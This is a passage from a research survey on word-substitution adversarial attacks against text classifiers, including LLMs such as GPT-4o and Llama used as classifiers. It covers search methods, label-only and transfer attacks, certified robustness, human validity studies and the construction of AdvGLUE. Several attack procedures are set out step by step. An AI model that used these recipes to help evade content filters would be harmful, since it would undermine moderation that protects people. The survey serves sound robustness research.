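Particle swarm search also works on a population, but its members, called particles, move toward good solutions instead of producing offspring. In SememePSO, the attack by Zang and colleagues that takes its substitutes from HowNet, each particle is a version of the text. The search records the most damaging version each particle has reached and the most damaging version found by the whole swarm. In each round, a particle may copy words from either of these versions or try a new substitution. Particles mostly follow their own best version at first, which spreads the search out, and move toward the swarm's best later.

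Enhos and colleagues ran SememePSO on IMDB with 60 particles and at most 20 rounds. It fooled BERT on every review, but needed an average of 104,624 queries. The greedy attack PWWS succeeded 97.4% of the time with 1,439 queries. On these long reviews, SememePSO used 73 times as many queries to raise the success rate by less than three percentage points. The gain is larger on short texts, as in the SST-2 results of Zang and colleagues.

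In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods at a range of query budgets, keeping the substitutes and constraints the same to isolate the effect of the search. They recommend greedy search with a word ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm search otherwise.

### Attacks that see only the label

All of these searches use the model's probabilities to tell whether an edit helped. Label-only attacks don't have those probabilities, so they start from a heavily altered text that already fools the model and make it more like the original.

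Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, did this in three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes. Give up if it has not changed once 30% of the words are different.
2. Test each replacement by restoring the original word. If the model is still wrong, that word is a candidate for restoring. Restore the candidates one by one, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, and stop before the correct label returns.
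3. Improve the result with a genetic algorithm whose fitness is similarity to the original text. Reject any version that no longer fools the model.

The table shows the average share of words changed in attacks on BERT.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement only | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| Replacement and restoring | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Replacement and genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
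| All three | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The search can restore most of the replaced words in a long review, but it has to keep many of the replacements on SNLI because a short hypothesis contains few words that could change the label.

The complete label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, well below the accuracy under TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities. But TextFooler goes through the words once and enforces a minimum sentence similarity, while the label-only attack has no such minimum and can refine 30 versions of a text for up to 100 rounds. The lower accuracy therefore does not mean that labels are more informative than probabilities. Some of the label-only attack's successes are also doubtful. In one SNLI-style pair, it changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis, and the model correctly stopped classifying the pair as an entailment.

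With a small query budget, the attacker runs out of queries before the text is close to the original. LBA, by Guo and colleagues, saves queries by screening candidates before submitting them. It picks one of the positions changed at the start, inserts a random synonym and scores the new text without running the target model. The score rises with similarity to the original, fluency and the number of unchanged words. It also rises if earlier changes at that position often appeared in texts that fooled the model. LBA accepts the candidate with a probability that increases with the score, and queries the target model only if it accepts. It can also edit the same position again, which greedy methods usually do not do.

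With 400 queries per IMDB review, LBA fooled BERT 87.3% of the time and changed 4.2% of the words. Four other label-only attacks had the same success rate because they started from the same texts, but they changed between 14% and 23% of the words. TextFooler, with the same query limit, succeeded 40.3% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also attacked three larger language models that answer prompts. With 50 queries per MR review, LBA's success rate was 89.6% on Llama 2 7B, 96.6% on Vicuna 7B and 71.7% on a version of GPT-4o mini, where it changed about one word in five. People checked only the examples made against BERT, which used somewhat larger query budgets. Ten volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's IMDB texts but only 70.4% of its MR texts, so many of the successful attacks on short reviews may have changed the correct label.

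### Searching on surrogate models

Transfer attacks often fail if the search uses a single surrogate model. Maheshwary and colleagues edited IMDB reviews to fool BERT, but two other networks still classified 85.0% and 86.9% of the edited reviews correctly. TextFooler's edits transferred just as poorly.

SEP-Attack looks for edits that fool several surrogate models at once. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues used ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are similar to BERT, together with a recurrent and a convolutional network. Since the attacker cannot know which surrogate most resembles the target, SEP-Attack tries four weightings of their probabilities. For each weighting, it runs ten rounds of word replacements, deliberately exceeding its limit on changes and then undoing the least useful ones.

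The attack then chooses ten of the resulting texts to submit to the target. It gives priority to texts that still fool the surrogates after a few more words change, because a text that works only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer. The attack succeeds if any of the ten fools the target. The table compares this attack with the best of six attacks that could each query BERT 100 times.

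| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG's News | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% |

The limit of 100 queries explains much of the gap on long texts. TextFooler's ranking alone takes about 215 queries on an average IMDB review, so in most reviews TextFooler ran out of queries before replacing a word, and it succeeded 7.1% of the time. The surrogates were also trained for the same datasets as BERT, which a real attacker may not be able to do. The final selection of candidates contributed little, as the success rate on AG's News was still 58.4% without it.

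SEP-Attack also worked on systems less similar to its surrogates. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud's sentiment service and 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's. Against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of news items.

### When the set of labels varies

Most attacks assume that the model picks one label from a fixed list. Some classifiers give a text several labels, and a language model may answer "happy" when the list of options contains only "joy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack called TDOA for these cases. It replaces the changing labels with a few broad groups:

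1. Ask the target to label 50 texts. Turn each text and its labels into vectors, and sort the results into three clusters of similar items.
2. Train a surrogate to predict which cluster a text belongs to.
3. For each text under attack, find the cluster that is farthest from it in meaning. Delete words in turn to see which deletions make the surrogate favor that cluster, then replace those words with synonyms.
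4. Stop when the surrogate's answer changes or the similarity to the original text falls to 0.94, and submit the result to the target.

The researchers tested the attack on Twitter messages labeled with six emotions and on SST-5, a version of SST with five grades of sentiment. The table gives the success rates when TDOA submitted one candidate per text and when it submitted up to five.

| Target and dataset | One query | Up to five queries |
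|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, emotions | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, SST-5 | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1, emotions | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1, SST-5 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

These counts leave out the queries used to label the 50 texts. The definition of success is also generous, because any change in the label counts. A move from "very positive" to "positive" is a success on SST-5, even though a synonym's softer wording might justify the new label. A move from "joy" to "happy" would also count. For classifiers that give several labels, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the original labels that disappeared, which was between 29% and 53% with one query.

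Recent attacks cover a wider range of targets than early ones, but many detailed comparisons still use classifiers no larger than BERT.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per text | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and Dynamic Select | Probabilities | No fixed limit | DistilBERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5, Llama 3 |
| GAversary | Probabilities | 89 to 218 on average | Convolutional and recurrent networks, BERT |
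| LBA | Labels | 50 to 1,000 | Convolutional and recurrent networks, BERT, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, GPT-4o mini |
| SEP-Attack | Labels, after a search on surrogates | 10 | Convolutional and recurrent networks, BERT, two cloud services, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 |
| TDOA | Labels, after a search on a surrogate | 1 or 5, plus the 50 labeled texts | BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with multiple labels, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |

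### What a failed search shows

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test items it labels correctly under every allowed combination of substitutions. An attack can show that an item isn't robust by finding one combination that makes the model mislabel it. If the attack finds none, the item may be robust, or the search may have missed a combination that works. After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

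The bound can be far too high when the search is weak or stops early. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT on 56% of news items with 300 queries per item. LBA and the other label-only attacks fooled it on 88% with the same number of queries, though under different constraints.

Certification instead proves that no allowed combination of substitutions can change the model's answer. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 items correctly, an attack flips 60 of those labels, and a proof covers 20 of the other 30. The model's robust accuracy is then between 20% and 30%, because neither the attack nor the proof settles the remaining ten.

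### Interval bounds

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) obtained such proofs in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* by using interval bound propagation. This method replaces each number in the network with a range that covers every allowed substitution, then calculates how the ranges change from layer to layer.

Take a toy model that represents each word by one number, adds the numbers up and subtracts 0.5. It answers "positive" if the result is above 0. The text is "great film", and these are the allowed words:

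| Position | Allowed words | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First | great (2.0), superb (2.4), fine (1.2) | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Second | film (0.1), movie (−0.2) | −0.2 to 0.1 |

The sum is at least 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and at most 2.4 + 0.1 = 2.5, so the result lies between 0.5 and 2.0. This proves the model answers "positive" for all six combinations, without testing each one. For a 20-word review with ten options per word, the same method needs the ranges of 200 word vectors and one pass through the network, instead of 10^20 queries.

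The proof can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose a network feeds the sum s from the example into two units, max(0, s) and max(0, s − 1), and subtracts the second from the first. Since s is at least 1, the difference is always 1. But the interval method treats the two units as if they could vary independently. It gives the first a range of 1.0 to 2.5 and the second a range of 0 to 1.5, so it allows the difference to be as low as −0.5. In a network with many layers, errors like this accumulate until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

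Certified training reduces this problem by calculating the worst loss the ranges allow and adjusting the model's parameters to lower it. The model learns to classify the texts while keeping its ranges narrow. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues' models kept 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on texts with random substitutions. Because these figures come from an attack, they are upper bounds on accuracy against all allowed substitutions, and the accuracy that the ranges can prove cannot be higher.

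Growth-bound methods instead limit how fast the output can change with each input number. In the toy model, the score changes by 1 when a word's number changes by 1. "Great film" scores 1.6, and the allowed substitutions can lower the two words' numbers by at most 0.8 and 0.3, so the score cannot fall below 0.5, the same bound as before. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) trained recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks to keep these rates of change small.

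Any such guarantee depends on the list of allowed words. If the first position in the toy example also allowed "passable", with a value of 0.6, the lowest possible result would be 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the proof would fail. In this case an attack exists, since the model would label "passable movie" negative. But "passable" is much weaker praise than "great", so including it may require the model to keep its answer when the correct label has changed. A shorter list makes the proof easier but leaves out words that an attacker could use. Even a proof for every word in a thesaurus doesn't cover substitutes that BERT proposes from the context, or typing errors.

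## Attack success against meaning, grammar and label

Some edited texts fool the model and pass an attack's automatic checks even though they are ungrammatical or have changed in meaning. Counting them inflates the attack's success rate, so several research groups have asked people to judge the edits. Their estimates of how many successful attacks are genuine adversarial examples range from a few percent to more than 90%, largely because the groups asked different questions.

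### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints an attack may place on an edited text into four kinds. They illustrated each with an edit to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | Edit that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compare" becomes "Shall I compares" |
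| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", and "compare" becomes a jumble of letters and symbols |
| Non-suspicion | A reader does not suspect tampering | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Attackers usually want to keep the meaning because that usually keeps the correct label the same. But if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label. Substitutions that change the meaning but not the label are more common. For example, replacing one city with another in a positive film review changes what the review says, but it is still positive.

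Few attackers need all four. A student trying to get a plagiarized paper past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone who shares an illegal copy of a document doesn't have to hide the alterations, because downloaders know about them and don't mind.

### Human ratings of two attacks

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks whose inventors had said their edits preserve meaning and grammar: TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack against a recurrent network on IMDB, using 1,000 texts from each dataset.

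Morris and colleagues suspected that the questions put to judges in earlier studies were too easy. Jin and colleagues had asked whether the original and altered texts were similar, and judges may say yes simply because the texts differ by only a few words. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an acceptable edit should average at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would probably agree with the new label.

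LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples from the two attacks, cases of "a" before a plural word rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Cases of "to" before the wrong form of a verb rose from 2 to 123.

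To test for suspicion, the researchers mixed original MR reviews with ones that TextFooler had altered and asked judges which were which. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method with stricter rules. It raises the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between sentence vectors to 0.98. They chose both thresholds from human ratings. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

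| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, success rate | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted, success rate | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| TextFooler, meaning rating | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| TFAdjusted, meaning rating | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The edits also became less noticeable, and judges told altered MR reviews from originals 58.8% of the time, but the Yelp rating was still slightly below the threshold of 4.

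The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the fall in attack success. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence rule raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

The researchers also trained BERT on each attack's output. From 9,595 MR training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack, which contradicts Jin and colleagues' adversarial training results. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Wrong labels on some of TextFooler's examples could explain this, but so could the difference in the number of examples.

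TFAdjusted's low success rate against BERT may partly reflect its strict thresholds. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many replacements that people accept. They first tried a smaller correction, keeping TextFooler's thresholds but comparing every candidate with the original text instead of the latest version, so that small changes could not add up to a large one. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.7 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered it further, to 11.6% on AG's News and 25.2% on Yelp. BERT therefore looks much more robust when the text can't drift from the original, but how much more depends on the thresholds.

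### The same rules for different searches

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack. The attacks differ in both their search and their rules, so comparing these rates could not show which search was better. Morris and colleagues isolated the effect of the search by running both searches under the same rules, against BERT on MR.

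| Rules | Search | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of rules but used more than 40 times as many queries. Changing the rules moved the success rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search. TextFooler's lead in the published figures therefore came from looser rules.

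But those rules were not looser in every respect. Judges had rated TextFooler's edits as preserving meaning better than the genetic attack's, perhaps because TextFooler also checks the similarity of whole sentences. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, later compared eight attacks on efficiency, effectiveness and imperceptibility together, since an attack can improve on one of these by getting worse on another.

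### Comparing attacks at equal strength

Another way to compare attacks fairly is to adjust each one until they all do the same amount of damage, then compare the texts. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) did this for six attacks on sentiment classifiers. It used HotFlip with word flips only, because the classifiers would have treated any misspelled word as unknown. FGM, FGVM and DeepFool add noise to the word embeddings, as an image attack does to pixels, then replace each noisy vector with the nearest real word. TYC finds new words in the same way but swaps them in one at a time. The sixth attack was TextFooler.

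The table shows results for a recurrent network with 96.8% accuracy on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. The scores are the similarity between the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts, multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Accuracy cut to 92–93% | Accuracy cut to 80–89% | Accuracy cut to 73–75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 17 | −13 | −34 |
| TYC | 39 | 12 | −8 |
| HotFlip | 67 | 48 | 38 |
| TextFooler | – | 89 | 84 |

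Every attack made the texts less similar to the originals as it grew stronger. The comparison favors TextFooler because Xu and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same network that TextFooler uses to filter its candidates.

Fluency also fell. The researchers used a language model to measure how much less probable the altered text was than the original, adjusting for length, with zero meaning no loss. Against a similar recurrent network, HotFlip's score fell from −3.5 at the weakest setting to −7.0 and then −9.8 at the two stronger ones. TextFooler's fell only from −1.6 to −2.8 between those two stronger settings. FGM and FGVM tended to produce strings of unrelated words.

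Replacing a single word in short movie reviews cut the classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 49.9% with TextFooler and to 30.1% with HotFlip. By contrast, the original HotFlip experiments produced just 41 word-level examples, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had allowed only close synonyms, whereas Xu and colleagues describe no such restriction on their version.

Crowd workers then judged texts from TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler, with 50 texts per attack at each of the weakest and strongest settings available. On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. HotFlip's texts were rated almost as natural as the originals at the weak setting and less natural at the strong one. TextFooler's texts at the strongest setting were rated slightly more natural than the originals. Xu and colleagues conclude that all the methods partly "cheat" by changing the sentiment of the text. Their evidence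 is mixed, because agreement with the original sentiment rose for HotFlip and TextFooler as the attacks grew stronger. With 50 texts per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The better-written examples worked less well against a different model. When the researchers tested the altered texts on a BERT classifier, TextFooler's fooled it least often and TYC's most often. TextFooler changes as few words as it can and stops as soon as the original model's prediction changes. At that point the two labels often have almost equal probabilities, so the same edits are unlikely to fool another model.

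HotFlip was the fastest of the three. At the strongest setting, these were the average times in seconds per example:

| Attack | Movie reviews (22 words on average) | Short Yelp reviews (34 words) | Longer Yelp reviews (82 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| TYC | – | 1.2 | 13.8 |

TextFooler slows down on longer texts because of its word ranking, which HotFlip does not need.

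### Why automatic filters let bad edits through

Stricter thresholds help only if the scores they apply to track meaning and grammar. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines both the substitute words that attacks consider and the filters meant to remove the bad ones.

Chiang and Lee first measured how often PWWS, which pools WordNet's synonyms for all of a word's senses, picks one from the wrong sense. In the review "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but "urge" and "advocate" belong to a different sense of "recommend". They used a program to identify the sense of each replaced word in 4,140 of PWWS's adversarial examples from AG's News. Of 26,600 replacements, 20% were synonyms in the right sense, 75% were synonyms in some other sense, and 4% were other forms of the same word. These shares are approximate because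 the program can misjudge a word's sense.

They also counted how many candidates of each kind were in the sets of 30 that other methods would offer for words in the same dataset. The table gives the averages.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
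| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee consider most words in the last column unrelated. Nobody rated those words by hand, and WordNet lists no synonyms for many words, so some words in that column must be acceptable replacements. Antonyms are rare in the BERT sets, but one antonym among 30 words may be enough for an attack to succeed.

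Chiang and Lee then tested whether a threshold on word similarity can pick out the right synonyms. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means random guessing. The threshold separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, and from random words with a score of at least 0.90. Against synonyms in the wrong sense, it scored only 0.63. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" in the embedding space than "commend" is. A high threshold therefore steers an attack toward changes of word form. For example, TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in the illustration by Morris and colleagues.

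Sentence encoders are even less selective. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item and measured how far the sentence vector moved. Even with common words chosen at random, the similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors whatever the remaining words mean, because most encoders are not trained to tell such sentences apart. Morris's *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) had exploited this by attacking the encoder itself, replacing words with antonyms while keeping the similarity as high as possible.

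Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to an incorrect form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per item. This undermines TFAdjusted's record of adding no grammatical errors, since its word rule favors changes of word form and its grammar check misses many of the incorrect ones. Some of its few remaining successful attacks are therefore ungrammatical.

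A trained model may judge fluency poorly. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to recognize acceptable sentences, but it rated some of the strings of unrelated words produced by the FGVM attack as very acceptable. They switched to a language model's probabilities, which agreed well with their human judges' ratings. Chiang and Lee recommend testing any filter on the kind of abnormal text that attacks produce before relying on it.

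### Counting the valid examples

Hauser and colleagues tried to estimate what share of successful attacks preserve meaning. Crowd workers rated 100 replacements from each of four attacks, shown in context. The researchers counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the change preserved the meaning. By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

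They called an attack valid only if every replacement was valid. If a share p of an attack's replacements is valid, the estimated chance that all replacements in a text with i of them are valid is p^i. For TextFooler, that is 24% with one replacement and about 1.4% (0.24³) with three. Averaged over the number of words each attack usually changes, the estimates were about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

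The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimates are, if anything, too high, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But valid replacements may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimates too low. In the extreme case, 24% of TextFooler's texts would contain only valid replacements and the rest would contain none, so 24% of its attacks would be valid. The standard is also strict for a task such as sentiment analysis, since a single doubtful word disqualifies a review even if its sentiment is obvious.

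Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label the sentiment of film and business reviews and say whether they thought a computer had altered each one. The texts were up to 50 words long and came from three datasets. Some were original and others had been altered by one of nine attacks, seven of which are in the table. The genetic attack is a faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues.

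| Texts | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

People could barely tell whether reviews altered by BAE and CLARE were positive or negative, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time. The papers that introduced the two attacks reported much better results. Both attacks take replacement words from a masked language model, which can suggest antonyms, and this may explain the poor results. For TextFooler and the genetic attack, which use counter-fitted embeddings, the share of altered reviews given the original label did not differ significantly from the share of unaltered ones.

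The participants were suspicious of texts from every attack, and when told how many words had changed, they identified 52% of the changed words. The study probably overstates how noticeable typical attacks are, because the researchers included equal numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of the words changed. More changes made people more suspicious and the meaning less clear, but did not affect how often they chose the original label.

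Participants also saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that errors did not make readers suspicious, since participants suspected 44.6% of the texts recorded as having errors and 73.0% of those recorded as having none. Those two categories may be reversed, because the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. A reversal would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors by this measure but the fewest when participants compared its texts with the originals.

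How many of TextFooler's successes count as valid depends heavily on the criterion. People label the reviews it alters almost as reliably as unaltered ones, so most of its successes are valid if the text only has to keep its label. But most of its individual replacements change the meaning of the surrounding words, and more than half of its texts look tampered with.

### Word swaps chosen by people

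When automatic attacks rarely succeed under strict rules, valid examples may be rare, or the programs may be bad at finding them. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) investigated this with 43 crowd workers, who tried to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel IMDB reviews by replacing words, without inserting or deleting any. The workers saw the new prediction after every change, and colors showed them which words the model relied on most.

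The workers fooled the model on 86% of the reviews when they could use any words they liked, and on 49% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the results, and the researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews for comparison. The last two columns cover successful attacks, and the query counts include only those that kept the sentiment.

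| Attack | Success rate | Kept the original sentiment | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Valid word-level examples exist, and a person can find some of them in about 11 tries. But people were no better than programs at keeping the sentiment label. Multiplying the success rate by the share of examples that kept their sentiment gives at most 28% of the reviews for people and 92% for TextFooler. Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, the human-written ones were not significantly more natural than those from any automatic attack.

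The difference in queries is also smaller than it looks, because Mozes and colleagues did not count the model runs used to color the words for the human workers. To color them, the interface replaced each word with an unknown one and measured how the model's confidence changed. TextFooler's 515 queries include its own ranking of the words. The workers also took far longer, averaging nearly two hours for four reviews, though the instructions required at least 15 changes to each review.

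One review in the study complains about "one of the dullest movies" the writer has ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes", and the model classified the review as positive. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", SememePSO with "deepest", and BAE with "liest", which is not a word. Readers still rated all four versions as clearly negative because the rest of the text made the sentiment clear. All four are valid if only the label must survive, but probably none is if each replacement must preserve meaning.

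### Whether the attacker needs fluent text

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an altered text that looks unnatural or has lost its meaning is not a real threat, even if it fools a classifier. Fake news and phishing emails have to convince a reader after they get past the filter, and a hateful message has no effect if nobody recognizes it as hateful. If so, an attack's practical success rate would be lower than its published rate wherever people read the output.

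This objection is weak when an attacker needs only to be understood. The writer of an abusive comment does not mind if "st.upid" looks deliberately altered, and readers of an illegal copy do not mind visible changes to its text. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the system being attacked, and that an attack does not need human approval if the system has no human readers. They ask researchers to state which situation they have in mind.

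The requirement that an attack preserve the label is harder to drop, because if a word swap turns an abusive comment into a harmless one, the filter makes no error by letting it through.

Researchers have more reason to insist on natural text when they study what a model understands than when they study whether someone can evade it. Chiang and Lee consider invalid examples unsuitable for measuring robustness because such examples are not reasonable inputs. Hauser and colleagues say that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis would be worth more than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words. They found that TextFooler's replacements on AG's News appeared a median of 18 times in the training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced. Many of TextFooler's successes may therefore show only that a model handles rare words badly, which is a different weakness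 from failing to recognize a common synonym.

### Newer checks, including language models as judges

TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* advises users to set thresholds from human ratings. Recent work follows this advice unevenly. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting word-level attacks, includes TFAdjusted among its four test attacks, but the other three are TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for models that process Bangla, relies on a similarity threshold to preserve meaning. The paper acknowledges that the similarity score can be too generous for very short texts and that no people have checked the examples.

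An attack with a good automatic score can still do poorly in a manual evaluation. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. In a manual evaluation, only 7% of its examples preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsensical. The researchers suspect that the language model supplied antonyms and other words with different meanings, and that removing words produced much of the nonsense. Almost all of these examples targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic edits.

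Large language models can both write the edits and judge them. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) keeps the usual steps of ranking words and replacing them with synonyms, but uses large language models to produce the examples. Both human judges and GPT-4 rated these examples better than those from earlier attacks.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated text, uses both a language model and people as judges in a larger audit of 36 types of attack. GPT-4o rated how well the attacks' output preserved meaning, and its average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5. Three people checked 300 of the rewrites and found at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the topic. The 92% can't be compared with the 4% that Hauser and colleagues estimated for TextFooler, because a rewrite can stay on topic while changing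 many details.

Language-model judges are much cheaper than people, and Guo and colleagues cite recent studies in which GPT-4o's judgments correlated well with human ones. They still recruited volunteers to check the labels of their own examples. A judge that agrees well with people on average may still miss a single changed word that reverses a label, as sentence encoders do. People also checked labels for AdvGLUE and TCAB, two collections of adversarial texts.

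## Test sets for sentiment and sentence classification

Researchers can compare the robustness of several models by testing them all on the same fixed collection of adversarial examples, called a static test set, or by running an attack separately on each model. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a static test set. It is an adversarial version of GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks.

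AdvGLUE covers five of GLUE's tasks. One is sentiment classification (SST-2), and the other four use pairs of texts. MNLI and RTE are entailment tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development data, which includes 872 sentences for SST-2. They turned the output of word-level attacks into test items in four steps:

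1. **Attack.** Run each attack on three surrogate models: a BERT classifier, a RoBERTa classifier and a group of RoBERTa classifiers that answer together. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, a version of TextBugger that makes only typos, and CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines these kinds of edit.
2. **Transfer filter.** Keep an example made against one surrogate only if it also fools the other two.
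3. **Limit on changes.** Drop any example in which the attack changed more than 15% of the words. A sentence of 20 words can have three changes.
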